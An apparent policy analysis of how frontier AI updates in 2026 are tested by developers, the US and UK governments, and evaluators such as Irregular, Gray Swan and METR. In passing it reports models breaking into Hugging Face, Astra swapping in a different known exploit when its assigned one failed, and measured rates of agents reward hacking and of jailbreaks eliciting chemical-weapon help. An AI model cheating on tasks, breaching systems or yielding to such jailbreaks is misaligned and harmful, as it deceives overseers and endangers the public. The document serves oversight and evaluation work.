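Most of the measured rise in the average came in two steps. GPT-5.5 scored much higher than GPT-5.4, which came out seven weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol added two or three points eleven weeks later. The version number rose by 0.1 both times, even though the first update was much larger.

If a developer had required a full assessment after any rise of 10 points, both a fixed and a moving baseline would have flagged GPT-5.5 and Astra but not Sol. This series therefore does not show a dangerous capability escaping assessment by growing in many small steps. However, the cards cover only some versions, and a developer may make many smaller changes between releases.

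The choice of test mattered more here than the choice of baseline. The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to OpenAI, Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which is a large improvement by that measure. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7 percent of the time even if the models were equally good, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

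### The Astra finding and OpenAI's response

On 9 July OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, partly because the model had not produced a complete working attack on hardened software in tests lasting several days. On 7 August, 29 days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. The tests of Sol were somewhat older than the July date suggests, because OpenAI had published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June.

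A rule requiring a full assessment every six months would have helped only if the count happened to start from the right date. The next assessment would have been due on 5 August, two days before the announcement, if the count started from the first High rating on 5 February. If it started from the July card, the assessment would not have been due until January 2027, four months after Astra's release.

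On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but the automated results were hard to interpret on their own because its training data may have included some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

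Expert-led tests provided the most direct evidence. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra a target and supervised it for safety, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

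The outside evidence was more mixed. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described expert-led successes against only one browser and one operating system. The company had to judge whether those successes would extend to other systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

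OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In response to the Astra results, it took further steps:

- It isolated test environments more strictly, encrypted stored copies of the model, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new security standards.
- It monitored all use of Astra with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
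- It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- It trained Astra to resist misuse, which raised the refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreak tests from 59 percent for Sol to 91.5 percent.
- When it released Astra on 3 September, it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI caught the change in time for the public release, with 27 days to add safeguards and a willingness to delay parts of the work, but late for internal development. Its framework requires safeguards against Critical capability during development, yet some work with Astra was running under controls that OpenAI then judged too weak. OpenAI does not say how long Astra had been capable of such attacks. The company had run automated tests on o3 at intervals throughout training, and doing the same for later models, with a fixed baseline, could help it detect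 such a capability sooner.

OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The breach involved Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. The breach does not prove that Sol's rating was wrong, because the other model played a key part and Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target. Because the unnamed model had not been released, outsiders had no system card to judge what it could do.

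### Whether public scores would have shown the change

Because many organisations test new models, it is less likely, though still possible, that gains will build up unnoticed. A large gain would probably soon appear in public scores. GPT-5.5 and Astra both improved on several tests at once, and an outside tester with access to either model could hardly have missed the improvement.

In Xu and Wu's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 in mathematics and in following instructions, and only slightly better in graduate-level knowledge. Those results gave no reason to check whether Sol had become better at hacking, yet the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack suggests that it may have improved substantially. Public cybersecurity tests would be a better guide than general ones, but Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly models can reach the maximum score on a public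 test, or the test can leak into their training data.

Public scores are also usually published when a model is released, but some of the risk comes earlier. For example, outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 2 only after the company's staff had begun using it. Most outside testers couldn't start testing Astra until 3 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI's internal tests had produced worrying results.

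## Which updates governments and outside evaluators test

Most outside testers had to wait for Astra's release, but a few organisations regularly test models earlier. They include government institutes in the US and the UK, and private evaluators such as Irregular and SecureBio. Europe's code requires outside evaluation of some models, but exempts those that are about as safe as an earlier one. Developers in the US and the UK take part voluntarily, and the US government has classified its method for deciding which models qualify for review.

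The US and UK governments began by testing an incremental update, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 under the same name and version number as the model it replaced. Before the release, the two countries' AI safety institutes tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with the older Sonnet, among other models, so they could see what the update had changed. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way. NIST, the standards agency that housed the US institute, had described the work as collaboration and exploratory research, so a bad result would not have blocked a release.

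The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

### The June order and the unpublished framework

In May 2026 the US centre signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quoted the centre's plan to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research".

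On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate review, described in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Federal agencies were to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. Developers do not have to take part, and the order, as quoted by NOTUS, authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

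The 30-day window is close to the 20 business days that the European code suggests. But it ends before the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. If the developer keeps training the model during the preview, the government will have tested an earlier version than the one the developer releases to the public.

For updates, a threshold based on ability has an advantage over one based on computing power. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small model distilled from a larger one could fall below that line and still be good at hacking, and the federal benchmarks could catch it. But those benchmarks measure only hacking, so getting better at biology would not make an update qualify. The developer also has to approach the government first, and it has little reason to if it expects a small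 improvement. Whether an update is tested therefore depends partly on what the developer expects the test to show, and OpenAI's framework has the same circularity. Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no rule on whether a new version of a covered model needs another review.

The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of models' offensive cyber abilities. The White House did not disclose the tests' metrics or say when companies would begin using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes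 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because published questions leak into training data and could help attackers. But the government could publish its rule for choosing models, such as "every version that scores higher than the last one we reviewed", without teaching anyone how to hack. Outsiders could then check whether an update had missed its review.

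### Releases limited at the government's request

The government had intervened in two releases before the framework existed. One was GPT-5.6, which only trusted partners could use until 9 July, 13 days after OpenAI published the preview system card. Thirteen days is long enough for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but too short for a new laboratory trial. The sequence also differed from that in the executive order, under which the government's window closes before any partner has the model.

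Irregular and the UK institute ran the other outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported. Those tests measured only hacking, so they could not show whether the update posed a greater biological risk.

After the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend both models until 1 July. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That report probably refers to the same episode.

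Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the exploit code in the Amazon report that led to the suspension. That comparison should ideally come before a suspension, because withdrawing a new model does not prevent a particular use if an older, public model can do the same thing. A government institute that already had results for the older models could make the comparison in hours, which is a good reason for it to test ordinary releases as well as alarming ones.

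### Britain's place in the queue

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Stan. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model".

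Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. It offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to expand access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both companies already offered a more powerful model, so US officials seem to apply the policy to less powerful models too. The reports do not establish that US agencies tested all three.

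Testing in sequence takes longer. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the British then took three weeks, government testing would last more than seven weeks. GPT-6 Sol followed GPT-6 Astra by 19 days. At that pace, a developer that didn't want to wait would release the model before testing ended, and the British results would arrive after millions of people had begun using it.

The two governments may run different tests, which would make the delay matter more. The UK institute's simulated network attack, for example, pointed to a gain in GPT-5.6 Sol that general benchmarks did not show. British testing of Anthropic's models did continue in some form, since the institute's December report on monitoring includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

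### What the September accord adds

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's (2026) summary of the two-page document, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions no specific provision on updates. The accord's commitments should still apply to updates, because the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and developers train and deploy updates much as they do other models.

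The accord also calls for an internal team to check these controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. Unlike Irregular or the UK institute, the auditor examines the company's process and need not test any model. That could suit a company with frequent releases, because an auditor who visited once a year could sample 20 updates, check which tests the company ran on each, and ask why it skipped other tests. But the auditor would not discover a dangerous ability that the company's own tests had missed.

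The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Outside tests of eleven releases

The table lists outside tests of 11 releases since August 2025. It classifies the releases by version number, which is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The last two rows include the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. "Not established" marks a gap in the record and does not mean that a developer refused to disclose something. Other outside tests may have taken place.

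| Release | Type | Outside testers | Known time and access | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | Major | Pattern Labs, METR | Pattern Labs allowed 50 turns per challenge | Before |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Incremental | Irregular | Not established | Before |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Incremental | Irregular, Apollo Research | Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge | Before |
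| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Incremental | Irregular, US government | Not established | Before |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Major | Bug bounty participants, UK institute, Amazon researchers | Over 1,000 hours for the bounty; a brief test by the UK institute | Amazon after, the others before |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Incremental | US government, UK institute, Irregular | 13 days between preview and public release | Before public release |
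| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Major | Irregular | 226 challenges in one test; length not established | Before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Incremental | Not established | The UK institute had no access before release | Not established |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Incremental | UK institute | A pre-release version; length not established | Before |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Incremental | SecureBio, Gray Swan | SecureBio had 15 weekdays and an early version without its separate classifiers; Gray Swan ran 16 evaluations | SecureBio before, Gray Swan at or after release |
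| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Incremental | Gray Swan | 8 evaluations | At or after release |

Outside testers do examine incremental updates. Each OpenAI update in the table was tested by at least one of them before public release. The table has less information on Google and Anthropic because most of its rows come from OpenAI's system cards.

An outside tester named in the third column may have assessed only part of the model. Irregular tests hacking, SecureBio tests biology, and Apollo Research looked for sabotage. If an update has one outside tester, the developer may still be the only one to have checked the other dangerous subjects. It is also hard to find out how long a test lasted. SecureBio's dates are the clearest in the table, and without such dates a reader cannot tell whether a test took an afternoon or three weeks.

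### Gray Swan's tests of each new release

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, tests new releases on them and publishes the results. By early December 2026 its tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data.

Test results can differ substantially between releases a few days apart. In a test of reward hacking, or cheating by an AI agent to complete ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, in 8.0 percent. A customer or regulator with results for only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The two may be different kinds of model rather than successive versions, which is another reason to test both.

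Two other benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Each score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7 percent for Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try more than once, and over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 69 percent for Neon and 25 percent for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer may block the account, but a determined attacker can still have good odds when the score looks close to zero.

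These benchmarks measure safeguards and behaviour, not dangerous capabilities. Gray Swan tests new releases as they appear, but it doesn't test them all equally thoroughly. It had tested 54 models on the chemical and biological safeguards and only 20 on reward hacking, and it ran twice as many evaluations on GPT-6.2 Astra as on Neon.

Gray Swan partly avoids the problem of stale tests by paying the public to find new attacks. Since September 2024 it has run 19 competitions, in which people have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models without knowing which model they were attacking. In the competition that ended on 27 November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. New attacks make the tests more realistic but the success rates harder to compare over time. If the success rate against a model rises from one competition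 to the next, the model may have become more vulnerable or the attackers may have improved. Including the same older model in every competition would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### METR's use of trends to cover later models

METR, by contrast, often examines some models closely and uses the trend in their abilities to draw conclusions about models it has not tested. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend about six months ahead and argued that models that stayed on it would probably still lack the abilities needed to improve themselves dangerously or operate beyond human control.

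If the time horizon is now H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

METR has estimated that models' time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long term and about every four months more recently. Starting from 2.7 hours, it would reach 4.9 hours after six months at the slower rate and 7.6 hours at the faster one. If the danger began at a hypothetical 40 hours, models would take 27 months to reach it at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one, so METR could safely leave several updates untested at either rate.

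This saves a lot of work. GPT-5.2, for example, came out about a month after METR's report, within the period it covered. The method also avoids the problem of a moving baseline, because it counts all the progress expected since the last tested model.

Projecting scores from earlier models fails when progress suddenly speeds up. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, an evaluator who projected the small gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol forward would have expected about 30 percent from Astra eight weeks later, but Astra scored 59 percent. A trend based on more models would have come closer, but probably would not have predicted a gain of 31 points.

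METR also measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, so they provide little evidence about a model's ability in biology. A trend in ability also does not describe a model's propensities, which can get worse from one update to the next even as its ability rises at the expected rate.

A few automated tests on each release would make the extrapolation much safer. If METR expected a time horizon of 5 to 8 hours and an update reached 12, it could stop relying on the trend and examine that model in full. The developer could run the tests itself and send METR the results, but METR would then have to trust the developer's elicitation.

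### Limited staff and divided loyalties

The number of models an outside body has to test at once is the release rate multiplied by the length of each test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released at least 15 models in the 79 days from 1 September to 18 November 2026, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos as one. If every model had a 30-day government review, about six would be under review on a typical day (15/79 × 30). With a two-day automated test, there would usually be one or none.

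CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Fifteen releases in 79 days is about 69 a year, so spending the whole budget on testing them would allow about $145,000 for each. That might pay for automated tests and a few weeks of expert time, but not for a large uplift study. This is only a rough guide, because CAISSI has other work and other agencies have their own budgets for the classified tests.

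The centre has also been short of leadership. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

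By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be right, but the public is worse off without the published research, whoever is in charge. Developers can still fix problems found in unpublished tests, but other evaluators can't use the results as a baseline for the next version.

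The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that in the classified review, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, with federal agencies still making the final decision. The paper acknowledges that this would take more time and resources, but considers that manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. That seems right for a few major models a year, but with 69 releases, another round of review would make the queue longer.

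Private evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer decides how long they get and which version they see. Testing released models, as Gray Swan does, avoids that dependence but comes too late to influence the launch.

### Every update or a few in depth

An invented example shows what an outside body gives up with each choice. Suppose there are 60 releases a year, three of which cross a capability threshold, and the body has 120 staff-weeks for testing. A quick test takes one staff-week and catches 60 percent of crossings, while a deep test takes ten and catches 95 percent.

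| Plan | Crossings found per year |
|---|---|
| 12 deep tests of releases chosen at random | 0.6 |
| 12 deep tests, chosen well enough to include two of the three crossings | 1.9 |
| 60 cheap tests, then 6 deep tests of the models that raised an alarm | 1.7 |

The third plan assumes that false alarms are rare enough for six deep tests to cover every alarm, which means that at most about 7 percent of harmless releases trigger one. It finds nearly as many crossings as the second plan without relying on anyone to guess correctly beforehand. Evaluators who choose by version number or the developer's description would probably do worse than the second plan assumes.

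Selective testing is most justified where automated tests work poorly. If automated questions caught only 20 percent of crossings in biology, the third plan would find about 0.6 a year, no better than choosing at random. Outside experts in biology should therefore examine a few models thoroughly. They can also find problems that a capability suite would miss, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

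The case for testing every update is stronger for hacking, cheating and resistance to jailbreaks. Automated tests for these already exist and take days at most, and the results can change from one release to the next. Developers could give an outside body access two or three days before each launch without slowing their schedule much. The outside body should also choose one or two models a year at random for a deep test, whatever their scores, so that it learns what its quicker tests miss and developers can't predict which update will get the deep test.

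Tests timed to public releases still leave out models that only employees use. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An outside body that tested every public update from Anthropic would have missed the company's unreleased Model 2.
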